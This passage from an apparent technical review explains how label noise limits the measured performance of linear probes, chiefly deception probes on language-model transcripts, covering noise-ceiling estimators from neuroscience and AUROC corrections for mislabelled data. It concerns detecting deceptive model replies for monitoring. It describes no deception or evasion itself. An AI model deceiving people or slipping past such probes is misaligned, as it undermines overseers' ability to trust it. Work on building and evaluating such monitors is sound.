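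Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding what to repeat. Some features of a procedure are noise to average over, and they call each repetition that varies such a feature a replicate. Other features change the question being studied, so researchers need to report the results for each setting separately. A feature counts as noise only if the reported result doesn't specify its value and its values are interchangeable. Researchers should decide which features are noise before they analyse the data.

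Under this rule, differences in the wording of a judge's instructions are usually noise, if all the wordings ask for the same thing. Whether the judge can read the model's private reasoning is a setting, and so is whether deception is defined as "said something false" or "intended to mislead". Annotators drawn from the same pool are replicates, but if a paper reports "expert labels", crowd workers are not replicates of the experts.

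A re-sampled transcript can be either a repeated measurement or a new example, depending on the claim being tested. If the claim is that activations on a prompt predict how often the model will lie in reply, each new reply is a repeated measurement, and the share of deceptive replies is a better label than a single reply. If the probe is applied to the activations of one specific reply, a new reply is a new example with its own true value. Treating it as a repeated measurement would count real differences in the model's behaviour as label noise.

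Label reliability also matters for the probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained to predict whether a model will solve a problem. Li and Ni measured the difficulty of test questions for 15 language models, varying the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options. For every model, difficulty measured with a single wording and order had a reliability of at most 0.65. If a probing claim is about a problem's difficulty in general, labels this noisy would limit the probe's correlation with them to about 0.81. This source of noise disappears if the claim is only about one exact prompt and the model answers deterministically.

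Averaging results across settings that really differ can hide a reversal in which model does better. On the science test ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. On average, Qwen led by 6.4 points. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and pooling the settings produced a single winner in 15 of them. They recommend separating settings when in doubt, because separating two that agree only reduces statistical power somewhat.

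### Why agreement is not the ceiling

A common shortcut is to take the agreement between two annotators as the best score a probe could reach. For correlations, this ceiling is too low. Let L₁ and L₂ be two ratings of the same items. Their errors are independent, so all they share is the true value, and their covariance is τ². Their correlation is therefore

Corr(L₁, L₂) = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = ρ₁.

A perfect probe outputs T itself. Its covariance with a rating is also τ², but its own standard deviation is only τ, so

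Corr(T, L₁) = τ² / (τ √(τ² + σ²)) = √ρ₁.

A perfect probe correlates more strongly with an annotator than two annotators correlate with each other, because only one of the two sets of scores contains noise. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.64, a perfect probe correlates at 0.80 with either annotator's ratings and at 0.88 with their average.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of items and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of the time. A probe that is always right matches either annotator on 90% of items. If the two classes are equally common, this is equivalent to the previous example, because 82% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 and 90% accuracy to a correlation of 0.80.

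As with the share of headroom, a ceiling that is too low makes the probe look better than it is. Suppose a probe correlates at 0.60 with single ratings. It appears to reach 94% of the ceiling if the agreement of 0.64 is used as the ceiling, but only 75% of the correct ceiling of 0.80. A reviewer who accepts the 94% figure will blame the labels for a shortfall that comes from the probe, the activations or the inputs.

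*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the neuroscience literature and suggests that this mistake is the most common reading of split-half reliability. Split-half reliability looks like a correlation, but it gives the maximum share of variance that a perfect model could explain. In the example above, 0.64 is therefore the ceiling for R², not for a correlation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) follows the correct procedure. It correlates the average ratings of two groups of people, applies the Spearman–Brown formula and then takes the square root.

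### Simulated annotators

The belief that agreement between annotators limits machine learning performance has persisted despite published counterexamples. By 2017, Boguslav and Cohen had found 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators, on tasks that included deception detection. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to show why this happens in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled each item positive with a probability that rose with a single number x. The researchers trained a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as many linear probes, on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator. They then compared the classifier and both annotators on 100 new items.

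Over 100 repetitions, the classifier's average F1 score (a measure that balances missed positives against false alarms) was 0.67 against the annotators' labels, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was about 0.35 between the classifier and the annotators and 0.16 among the annotators. The classifier scored higher because it had learned to always choose the more likely label for each input x, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one.

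Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, varied how consistent they were, and let them use a second piece of information that the classifier never received. They also tested a classifier that chose its answers at random according to its predicted probabilities. Agreement exceeded the classifier's score in only 8 of 54 combinations, and seven of those involved the randomised classifier. The other involved an ordinary classifier and annotators who were very consistent, had identical thresholds and relied heavily on the information the classifier lacked.

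Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the classifier's advantage, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The classifier also beat the annotators' agreement in a more realistic case, with a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a little missing information. The simulations are very simple, with one or two input variables, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agreement is an upper limit on performance. That claim seems plausible because agreement and classifier performance were correlated across repetitions in the simulations (0.48). Scoring above the agreement is therefore not a sign of a mistake, and a probe that only equals it may have plenty of room to improve.

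### When the errors fall on hard items

The ceiling can also be as low as the agreement rate. In the example with 90% accuracy, every item is equally likely to be mislabeled. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) instead assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If 64% of items are easy and the coin is fair, two annotators again agree on 82% of items, but no probe can be expected to match either annotator on more than 82%, because nothing in the input predicts a coin flip.

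Both examples are extremes of a general rule. If each of two annotators independently labels an item positive with probability p, they agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible prediction matches either annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. That is never less than the agreement, and the two are equal only when p is 0, ½ or 1. Averaging over all items, an agreement rate of A is compatible with any accuracy ceiling in the range

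A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

For an agreement of 82%, the ceiling lies between 0.82 and 0.90. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a slightly looser limit that also covers more than two classes. If two annotators both have accuracy a, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right on at least a fraction a² of the items. They agree whenever both are right, so if their agreement rate is A, a can be at most √A, which is 0.906 for an agreement of 82%. Their accuracy may be lower than this limit, since annotators who make the same mistakes also agree.

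Labels with a high kappa can therefore still contain a good deal of noise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider 1,000 items on which two annotators agree 900 times, for a kappa of 0.8, which researchers usually accept as good. Under their model, about 800 items are easy, and the annotators label the other 200 at random, agreeing by luck on about 100. Even if a researcher keeps only the items on which both annotators agree, about 11% of the labels are still random, with a 95% upper limit of 13.8%. Requiring a third annotator to agree would leave about 50 lucky agreements among 850 items, or 6%.

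One recommendation is to test only on items that all annotators agree on and to report an estimate of the remaining noise. Restricting the test set this way makes the score less affected by label errors but limits the claim to clear-cut cases. That may be a poor trade-off for a deception probe, because ambiguous replies are often the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

### Spending a labelling budget

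A researcher who can collect 1,000 labels could label 1,000 transcripts once, 500 twice or 100 ten times. For training a probe, labeling more transcripts is usually better, because random errors largely cancel out across examples. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn et al., 2024) cites earlier work that reached this conclusion for training data in general.

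For test labels, the answer depends on the metric. Suppose that the researcher wants to estimate a probe's correlation with the true values, that the correlation is fairly weak, and that the reliability of the labels is known. With B labels in total and k per transcript, the standard error after adjusting for label noise is roughly

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ₁) / (Bρ₁)).

With 1,000 labels and a reliability of 0.64, this gives 0.040 for one label per transcript, 0.051 for two and 0.103 for ten. Averaging repeated labels reduces noise, but labeling fewer transcripts lowers precision by more than the averaging raises it.

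The reliability is usually unknown, so some transcripts need a second label. Labelling 100 transcripts twice would give a standard error of about 0.06 for a reliability of 0.64, and about 0.04 for the resulting ceiling of 0.80. The researcher could therefore label 900 transcripts and give 100 of them a second label. Those 100 should be chosen at random, because choosing the transcripts that seemed hardest would exaggerate the noise.

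Homan and colleagues reached a different answer for another task, detecting that one model's outputs are closer to human ratings than another's. They simulated ratings with distributions fitted to real data on toxic and offensive language. When they measured each model's average absolute distance from the mean human rating, a fixed budget was better spent on more ratings per item, up to 100. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference. When they instead counted the items on which each model was closer, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. Noise in an item's mean rating changes each model's distance from it, but often doesn't change which model is closer. Their study compared models, not probes, so the numbers don't apply directly, but a researcher who reports a probe's absolute error has the same reason to collect repeated ratings.

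The cost of the transcripts matters too. If producing a transcript costs as much as c labels, minimising the standard error for a fixed total cost gives

best number of labels per transcript ≈ √(c(1 − ρ₁) / ρ₁).

If a long agent transcript costs as much as ten labels, the best number of labels per transcript is about two when the reliability is 0.64 and about six when it is 0.20.

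## Estimating the ceiling for graded labels with methods from neuroscience

If annotators differ only by random error, the noise ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the reliability. But real annotators also differ in what they look for and sometimes share mistakes. Neuroscientists have worked on similar problems for more than twenty years, because the brain's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. They now use five common estimators of the noise ceiling. With only a few annotators, two estimators of the same ceiling can differ by a factor of almost two.

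### Why neuroscientists needed a ceiling

*How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?* (Sahani and Linden, 2002) pointed out that a model predicting a neuron's response from a sound cannot predict the part of the response that changes each time the sound is played. An R² of 1 was therefore an unrealistic target, and the realistic one was unknown. Some researchers compared the correlation between model and response with the correlation between two responses to the same sound, but the paper warned that this makes the model look too good. Using the agreement between two annotators as a probe's ceiling is the same mistake.

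Their solution was to split the variance of a response into signal power, which recurs whenever the sound does, and noise power, which doesn't. Averaging N responses leaves the signal power unchanged and divides the noise power by N, so

signal power = (N × variance of the average response − average variance of a single response) / (N − 1).

Sahani and Linden played random chords to anaesthetised mice and rats, repeating each sequence 10 or 20 times, and analysed the 92 of 205 recordings that had clear signal power. Models that were linear in the sound's spectrogram accounted for at most 40% of that signal power. As a check, they applied the same method to simulated neurons that were almost exactly linear, and the linear models accounted for nearly all the signal power.

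A correlation of 0.5 can come from an excellent model of noisy data or from a poor model of clean data, as Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*. Hsu and colleagues (2004) had proposed dividing the correlation by its highest possible value, which they estimated by comparing one half of the trials with the other. Schoppe and colleagues showed how to calculate that value directly from the signal power, without repeatedly splitting the trials.

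These methods apply to probes because neuroscientists often train a linear readout from an artificial network's activations to predict a brain recording, which amounts to training a linear probe with the recording as its label. A repeated trial corresponds to one annotator's ratings of the whole test set, and each image or moment of a film corresponds to a transcript. The noise is in the target in both settings, so the square-root relation also applies to probes. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (Ahmed, Downer and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation for brain recordings, dividing its model's correlation by the square root of the correlation between trials.

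The resulting ceiling accounts only for noise in the test labels. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) calls it the "test-data-noise ceiling" and defines it as the expected score of the true model after unlimited training. A probe trained on few examples needs a separate correction for limited data.

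### Five estimators for two ceilings

Suppose k annotators rate every transcript. As before, τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² the variance of the random errors. A researcher can compare the probe with the average rating or with each annotator separately, and the two scores have different ceilings:

ceiling for the average = √(τ² / (τ² + σ²/k))

ceiling for one annotator = √(τ² / (τ² + σ²)).

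As the number of annotators, k, grows, the ceiling for the average approaches 1, but the ceiling for one annotator stays the same because extra annotators don't make that person's ratings less noisy. Maier and colleagues analysed two estimators of the first ceiling and three of the second.

| Estimator | How to calculate it | Ceiling it estimates | Error if annotators differ only by random noise |
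|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | √(2r / (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the averages of two halves of the annotators | Average | None, if they are equally noisy |
| Across-trial variance | √((V − W/k) / V), where V is the variance of the average ratings and W the typical variance among the ratings of one transcript | Average | None |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlation of one annotator with the average of the others | One annotator | Too low |
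| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlation of one annotator with the average of all, that annotator included | One annotator | Usually too high |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Correlation of one annotator with a regression on the others' ratings | One annotator | Too low |

The last column assumes many transcripts. In the across-trial method, the researcher first subtracts each annotator's average, so that a strict annotator doesn't look like a noisy one. The expression under the root is then the two-way intraclass correlation for the average rating.

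Leave-one-out correlation underestimates the ceiling because the average of the other annotators still contains noise. Trial-to-mean correlation compares each annotator with an average that includes their own errors, which raises the estimate. The estimate is above the true ceiling as long as the annotator's noise variance is at least half the group's average, but it can fall below the ceiling for an unusually careful annotator. With τ² = 1, four annotators and an average noise variance of 3, an annotator whose noise variance is 0.3 gets an estimate 19% below the true ceiling.

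The split-half method also assumes that annotators are equally careful. Suppose one of two annotators makes no errors and the other has a noise variance of 6, with τ² = 1. The true ceiling for their average is 0.63. The across-trial method gives this value, but the split-half method gives 0.74.

### A worked example with four annotators

If four equally noisy annotators have signal variance τ² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 3, a single rating has a variance of 4, of which a quarter is signal. The true ceiling for one annotator is √(1/4), or 0.50. The average of the four has a variance of 1 + 3/4 = 1.75, so its ceiling is √(1/1.75), or 0.756.

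Both estimators of the ceiling for the average give the correct value, 0.756. In the split-half method, the average of each two-annotator half has a variance of 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, so the halves correlate at 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the estimate is √(0.8/1.4) = 0.756. In the across-trial method, V is 1.75 and W is 3, so the estimate is √((1.75 − 0.75)/1.75) = 0.756.

For one annotator, the estimators disagree. The average of the other three has a variance of 1 + 3/3 = 2 and shares only the true value with the remaining annotator, so

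leave-one-out correlation = 1 / √(4 × 2) = 0.354.

The average of all four also shares a quarter of that annotator's noise, so

trial-to-mean correlation = (1 + 3/4) / √(4 × 1.75) = 0.661.

Leave-one-out prediction gives 0.354 here too, given enough transcripts, because the best regression weights the three equally noisy annotators equally.

Suppose that a probe's output correlates at 0.40 with single annotators' ratings. The probe reaches 80% of the true ceiling, but leave-one-out correlation would put it at 113% and trial-to-mean correlation at 60%. Researchers could therefore conclude from the same data either that the probe had recovered everything the labels allow or that it had missed 40% of it.

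More annotators bring the two estimates together, but slowly.

| Annotators | Leave-one-out | Trial-to-mean | True ceiling for one annotator | True ceiling for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

With two annotators, leave-one-out correlation is the correlation between their labels. Safety datasets rarely have ten annotators per transcript, so this bias matters more for probes than for a laboratory that can show an image eighty times. If the annotators are alike, estimating the signal and noise variances separately avoids the bias. In the example, W gives a noise variance of 3, V − W/4 gives a signal variance of 1, and the formula for one annotator then gives 0.50.

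### Matching the ceiling to the score

The ceiling and the reliability must both be calculated for the same number of ratings as the score. If the probe in the example correlated at 0.60 with the average rating, its score would be 79% of the correct ceiling of 0.756 but 120% of the single-annotator ceiling.

A similar mismatch led to a published correction in neuroscience. In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared computer models of vision with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They claimed that their best model, which combined layers of the image classifier AlexNet with category readouts, "fully explains" the human data. Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020) corrected the noise ceilings from that analysis in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*. The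 original analysis had averaged the data across participants to make them comparable with macaque recordings, but the ceilings reflected how much individual participants varied. The ceilings were therefore not upper limits on a model's score and, according to the correction, should not have been in the paper.

With ceilings suited to the averaged data and the fitted models, the best model no longer reached the lower bound of the ceiling. The shortfall was not statistically significant, so the model may still be close to the limit. Storrs and colleagues concluded that "fully explains" appeared overstated but that the paper's other claims still held. A claim of "ceiling-level" performance in a probing paper depends on the same choice of ceiling, and readers can check it only if the paper states whether the probe's score and the ceiling both refer to single ratings or to averages.

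### When annotators judge different things

The worked example assumes that all disagreement is random. But two annotators could make no random errors and still disagree because they understand "deceptive" differently. Suppose one rates how false a reply is, the other rates how evasive it is, and the two qualities are unrelated in this set of transcripts. Their ratings then have zero correlation, so the split-half ceiling is zero. The across-trial method also gives zero. If each annotator's ratings have a variance of 1, the variance of their average, V, is 0.5 and W is 1, so V − W/2 = 0.

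But the true ceiling is 1, because the average rating depends only on how false and how evasive each reply is, and a probe that read both from the activations could correlate with it perfectly. Even trial-to-mean correlation, which usually overestimates the ceiling, gives only 0.71 in this case.

Maier and colleagues call trials "heterogeneous" when they express the underlying signals in different proportions, as different people's brains do. All five estimators are then generally too low, apart from trial-to-mean correlation with few trials, because they count only what trials have in common. A low ceiling makes the corrected score too high. The data can't reveal how large the error is, because repeated trials from different people don't show which differences would recur. In the example with four annotators, the noise variance of 3 might really consist of 2 units of random error and 1 unit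 of stable personal judgement, unrelated from one annotator to the next. The correlations among the annotators would be the same, but the true ceiling for the average would be

√((1 + 1/4) / (1 + 3/4)) = 0.845.

If all 3 units were personal judgement, the ceiling would be 1. A probe that correlates at 0.60 with the average could therefore be at 79%, 71% or 60% of its ceiling.

This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/k for the average rating of k annotators, but it remains for single annotators' ratings however many annotators there are. With 1 unit of personal judgement, a probe trained on one annotator's ratings has a ceiling of √(2/4), or 0.71, but leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation both approach 0.50 as the group grows.

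Whether these estimates are too low for a particular probe depends on how the ratings were collected and what the probe predicts. If the same four people rate every transcript, their personal standards are a fixed part of the label, and a probe trained on their average can learn them. If each transcript goes to four people drawn at random from a large pool, the probe has no information about who rated it. Personal standards then act as random noise, and 0.756 is the correct ceiling for the average. Similarly, Maier and colleagues note that a single prediction shared by all trials avoids the bias in single-trial ceilings. A probe with one output for all annotators can't vary its prediction from one annotator to another, so with many annotators its ceiling is 0.50, not 0.71.

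The ceiling also depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is about the average rating the whole pool of annotators would give, the particular standards of the four people who took part should not count. Maier and colleagues similarly distinguish predicting recordings from being "brain-like". Only signals that most brains share should count as brain-like, which lowers the true ceiling. A probe trained on a fixed group of annotators may even exceed this lower ceiling by learning that group's habits, but the excess would not be evidence about the shared concept.

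Leave-one-out prediction can account for some of these differences because it weights the other annotators separately. Suppose a third error-free annotator considers both falsehood and evasiveness but gives evasiveness three times the weight. Her ratings correlate at 0.89 with the plain average of the other two, but a regression on their separate ratings predicts hers perfectly. The regression can't account for a quality that only she considers.

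The regression also needs many transcripts. If ten annotators each rate five qualities, it uses 45 predictors for each rating. With only a few hundred transcripts, it will fit noise and can predict worse than a simple average. The usual version extrapolates the estimate to infinitely many trials using a curve that levels off exponentially. According to Maier and colleagues, this curve levels off too soon and doesn't account for the regression's errors, and both problems lower the estimated ceiling. They suggest that this may explain why published models so often score above ceilings estimated this way.

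### Weak signal and few transcripts

A ceiling can also come out too high. When the labels contain little signal, the estimated correlation between halves varies around a value near zero and is sometimes negative. A negative number has no real square root, so researchers replace it with zero. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues do this because the best possible model would then perform at chance. The replacement raises the negative estimates but leaves the overly high ones unchanged, so the average estimate is biased upwards.

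Suppose two annotators rate 100 transcripts entirely at random. The true ceiling is zero, and the estimated correlation between their ratings has a standard error of about 0.1. The estimated correlation is negative in half of such studies, which gives a ceiling of zero, and in the other half the estimated ceiling averages about 0.35. With 10,000 transcripts, that average only falls to about 0.12, because taking the square root magnifies small errors near zero.

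This is dangerous when a researcher wants to claim that a model lacks a concept. A probe that correlates at 0.02 with these random ratings would seem to recover 6% of what was achievable, although the researcher could not have detected the concept with these labels even if the model had it. The researcher should first check that the annotators agree more than chance would allow, for instance by shuffling one annotator's ratings many times and recalculating the correlation. Ahmed and colleagues did something similar with recordings from the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys. They shifted the responses in time to measure how much agreement arises by chance, and kept 404 of 1,718 recording channels for their speech analysis. Their main result, a median corrected correlation above about 0.7 for the best network, applies only to the channels that passed this test.

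When researchers combine several splits, the order of averaging and taking the square root also matters. The formula in *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes a square root for each random split, then averages the results. According to its derivation, the estimator behaves badly when correlations are near zero or negative. The derivation also includes the example of a laboratory that used the estimator with hundreds of images and about 50 repetitions of each. Maier and colleagues recommend averaging over splits first and taking the root once, so that a few negative splits can offset the positive ones.

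Replacing impossible values also causes bias at the top of the scale. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated a perfect model of a neuron that responds to 362 stimuli, with four repetitions of each. The model's raw squared correlation averaged 0.67. Their correction, which subtracts the estimated noise from both the numerator and the denominator, raised the average to 1.00, and 90% of the estimates lay between 0.93 and 1.07. About half were above 1, and lowering those to 1 would have pulled the average below the true value. A perfect probe should likewise often get a corrected score slightly above 1.

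Pospisil and Bair also compared published corrections. Six performed about equally well, including their own and the one by Schoppe and colleagues. The worst averaged an estimate of 1.04 when the true squared correlation was 0.5. In that simulation, the reliability of the averaged responses was about 0.5 and the raw squared correlation was 0.25, so dividing by the reliability gives the correct 0.5. Treating the reliability as the ceiling for the unsquared correlation would mean dividing by 0.5 squared, which gives 1.00 and would roughly account for the error.

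The corrected score should come with a confidence interval, but the usual way of computing one can fail. Pospisil and Bair tried resampling the repetitions of each stimulus, with 40 stimuli and four repetitions of each. For a strong model, the entire interval almost always lay below the true value, because resampling four noisy measurements adds more noise. Resampling four annotators per transcript would cause the same problem. With a better method, Pospisil and Bair found that the intervals for many real neurons ran from 0 to 1. In some modern datasets, up to about 40% of neurons failed even a lenient test of whether their data were good enough to evaluate a model.

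### Noise that annotators share

All five estimators assume that one annotator's random errors are independent of another's. If annotators share errors, the estimators count them as signal and overestimate the ceiling. In *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments*, Benjamini and Yu warned that correlated noise in brain scans can produce estimated ceilings on prediction accuracy that no model could reach, and they proposed a different estimator to account for it.

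Labelling can create the same problem. Suppose each transcript comes with a suggested score from a language-model judge whose answers vary from run to run, and all four annotators see the same suggestion. If that suggestion contributes 1 of the 3 units of noise variance, averaging the ratings can't remove that unit. The average rating then has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2/4 = 2.5, and its true ceiling is √(1/2.5), or 0.63. The across-trial method estimates the ceiling as √(2/2.5), or 0.89. A probe that correlates at 0.50 with the average rating has reached 79% of the true ceiling but appears to have reached 56%.

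An error that follows from the transcript itself, however, counts as signal. Maier and colleagues give the example of viewers whose heart rate changes at the same moment of a film. The change isn't neural activity, but it recurs at every showing, so a model of the film could in principle predict it. Likewise, if every annotator mistakes sarcasm for deceit, a probe can learn that mistake, and the estimated ceiling is still correct for predicting the labels.

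Slow changes over a session are easier to handle. Neuroscientists filter out a scanner's gradual drift. Annotators who label the transcripts in the same order may become stricter or more tired at the same points, so each should get a different random order.

### Tests on brain recordings

Maier and colleagues tested the estimators on three sets of recordings and on simulations designed to resemble them. Two sets came from experiments in which people viewed pictures from the THINGS image collection, and the analysis used one participant from each. The first contained brain scans, with 12 repetitions of 100 images and 1,049 small volumes of visual cortex. The second contained recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, with 80 repetitions of 200 images. The third contained brain scans of 16 people watching the first episode of the television series *Sherlock*, with 1,976 time points.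 Because each *Sherlock* trial came from a different person, those trials should be less alike than repetitions by one person.

In the simulations of a single participant, the split-half and across-trial methods matched the true ceiling, except that both overestimated it when there were few repetitions and little signal. Leave-one-out correlation approached the single-trial ceiling from below, and trial-to-mean correlation approached it from above. The real THINGS recordings showed the same pattern, and the split-half and across-trial estimates were almost identical.

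In the simulations of different viewers, the split-half and across-trial estimates were too low, though less so as viewers were added. Leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation converged to the same value, below the true ceiling. Trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling from about eight viewers onwards, so it no longer served as an upper bound. In the real *Sherlock* data, leave-one-out prediction gave higher values than leave-one-out correlation in both brain regions examined. That would be expected if viewers' brains differ, but it can also happen when they don't, because the regression used for prediction averages out more noise by combining many neighbouring measurements.

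The team also shortened the *Sherlock* recordings to see how the estimates depended on recording length. As recordings got longer, the error of the split-half and across-trial methods shrank roughly in proportion in the primary visual cortex, where the signal is strong. It shrank more slowly in the inferior temporal cortex, where the signal is weaker, as the theory predicts for measurements near zero.

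These tests support the formulas, but they can't establish the true ceiling of any real recording. The simulations used one version of the theory, and many combinations of settings reproduce the curves of the real data while implying different true ceilings. The recordings also cover only visual and audiovisual stimuli. The algebra applies to annotators wherever the assumptions hold, but the size of the biases will depend on how much the annotators differ, which brain scans don't measure.

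### Choosing an estimator

Maier and colleagues turn their results into recommendations, given here with annotators in place of trials.

| | Probe scored against the average | Probe scored against one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators differ only by random noise | Across-trial variance, which is unbiased with enough transcripts | Leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound |
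| Annotators also differ in judgement | Across-trial variance as a lower bound | The highest of leave-one-out correlation, leave-one-out prediction and its simpler variants, as a lower bound |

Simpler variants of leave-one-out prediction use fewer predictors, such as only the other annotators' ratings of the same quality or the average of those ratings. Researchers should choose among the variants on separate transcripts, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Transcripts built from the same prompt template should all go into either the regression's training set or its test set, just as neighbouring moments of a film should. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, the corrected score is an upper bound, and Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range.

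The across-trial method works with any number of annotators, whereas the split-half method needs an even number. But it requires W to use the unbiased variance, which divides by k − 1. Dividing by k, the default in some software, would raise the estimated ceiling in the worked example from 0.756 to 0.82.

For the average of four annotators, the ceiling is 0.57 for R², which needs no square root, compared with 0.756 for correlation. A probe can come closer to one ceiling than the other, because only R² depends on the scale of the predictions. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues show that this matters for models trained with regularisation, which shrinks the weights to prevent overfitting. If a probe gets the relative spacing of the transcripts exactly right but halves every difference between them, its correlation still reaches 100% of its ceiling, while its R² is 0.43, or 75% of its ceiling.

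The scale penalty can hide real information. Schoppe and colleagues mixed a good prediction of a neuron's response with 60% random noise. The result still followed some of the main peaks in the response, but the explained share of signal power, which is sensitive to scale in the same way as R², was −39%, while a constant prediction would have scored zero. A correlation judged against its own ceiling is therefore better for testing whether a model's activations contain information about a graded concept, and R² is more useful when a monitor will rely on the probe's actual numbers.

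## Estimating the ceiling for yes-or-no labels

Most safety probes predict a category, such as deceptive or honest, and researchers report their accuracy or AUROC. The square root of the reliability is not a ceiling for either metric, and the right ceiling depends on why annotators disagree. If every transcript has a definite true class and annotators sometimes make mistakes, researchers can calculate the ceiling from their error rates. If some transcripts are so ambiguous that careful annotators disagree, researchers need soft labels, which replace yes or no with the probability that a transcript is positive.

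### Random errors and AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of examples, so its ceiling depends on how often a pair contains a wrong label. Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and b the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. Let A be the clean AUROC, the score the probe would get with correct labels. A random pair of one labelled positive and one labelled negative has four possible combinations of true labels.

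| What the pair really contains | How often | Chance that the labelled positive gets the higher output |
|---|---|---|
| A positive and a negative, as labelled | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Two positives | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Two negatives | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| A negative and a positive, with the labels swapped | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

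*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this rule and showed that it also holds for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. Balanced error is one minus balanced accuracy. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) reached the same result in a different way.

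Suppose that half of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive and annotators mislabel 10% of each class. Each labelled group then contains 450 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, so a and b are both 0.10. A perfect probe (A = 1) gets an observed AUROC of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90.

### Rare positives

Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 transcripts are deceptive and that annotators are exactly as careful as before. They correctly label 45 of the deceptive transcripts, miss 5, and wrongly label 95 of the 950 honest ones as deceptive. Of the 140 labelled positives, 95 are wrong, so a is 0.68, while b is only 5/860, or 0.006. The factor 1 − a − b falls to 0.32, and a perfect probe gets an AUROC of about 0.66.

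The problem is hard to see from accuracy, because the perfect probe still has an accuracy of 0.90 on these labels. But a probe that always answers "honest" has an accuracy of 0.86.

Annotators' false alarms matter more here than their misses, because there are so many honest transcripts to mislabel. The table gives the AUROC of a perfect probe when annotators miss 10% of the positives.

| True share of positives | 10% of negatives mislabelled | 1% of negatives mislabelled |
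|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

With 5% positives, correcting all the misses but none of the false alarms would raise the ceiling only from 0.66 to 0.67. Rechecking the 140 labelled positives and removing the 95 false alarms would raise it to above 0.99. Rechecking 14% of the transcripts therefore removes nearly all the effect of the label errors, which makes it one of the least laborious improvements available to researchers studying rare behaviour.

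Rechecking a random sample of each labelled group also gives direct estimates of a and b. Agreement between annotators gives at best their overall error rate, and the same overall rate can produce very different ceilings. In the example, if the observed AUROC is 0.60, dividing the 0.10 above chance by 0.32 and adding 0.5 gives a clean AUROC of 0.82. If annotators had mislabelled 5% of the honest transcripts instead of 10%, the same observed AUROC would imply a clean AUROC of 0.71.

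The rule also covers test sets in which nobody has labelled the negatives. Researchers sometimes compare known cases of deception with ordinary model traffic and treat all of the traffic as honest. If 2% of that traffic is deceptive, b is 0.02 and a is zero, so a perfect probe scores 0.99. Treating unlabelled traffic as negative therefore does little harm when the behaviour is rare, unlike a few false alarms among the positives.

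### What the rule assumes

The rule requires that labelling errors don't depend on the activations within each true class. For instance, the 0.5 for a pair of negatives holds only if the mislabelled honest replies are a random sample of all honest replies. If annotators mostly mislabel honest replies that look deceptive, the probe may give those replies high outputs too, which would make the observed AUROC higher than the rule predicts.

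When the assumption holds, label errors shrink every probe's margin above chance by the same factor. The best layer still scores highest, so a researcher can find it without knowing a or b, but detecting the smaller differences between layers takes more test data. According to Menon and colleagues, balanced error is essentially the only error measure with this property for arbitrary random noise, apart from AUROC, which is an average of balanced accuracies over many thresholds.

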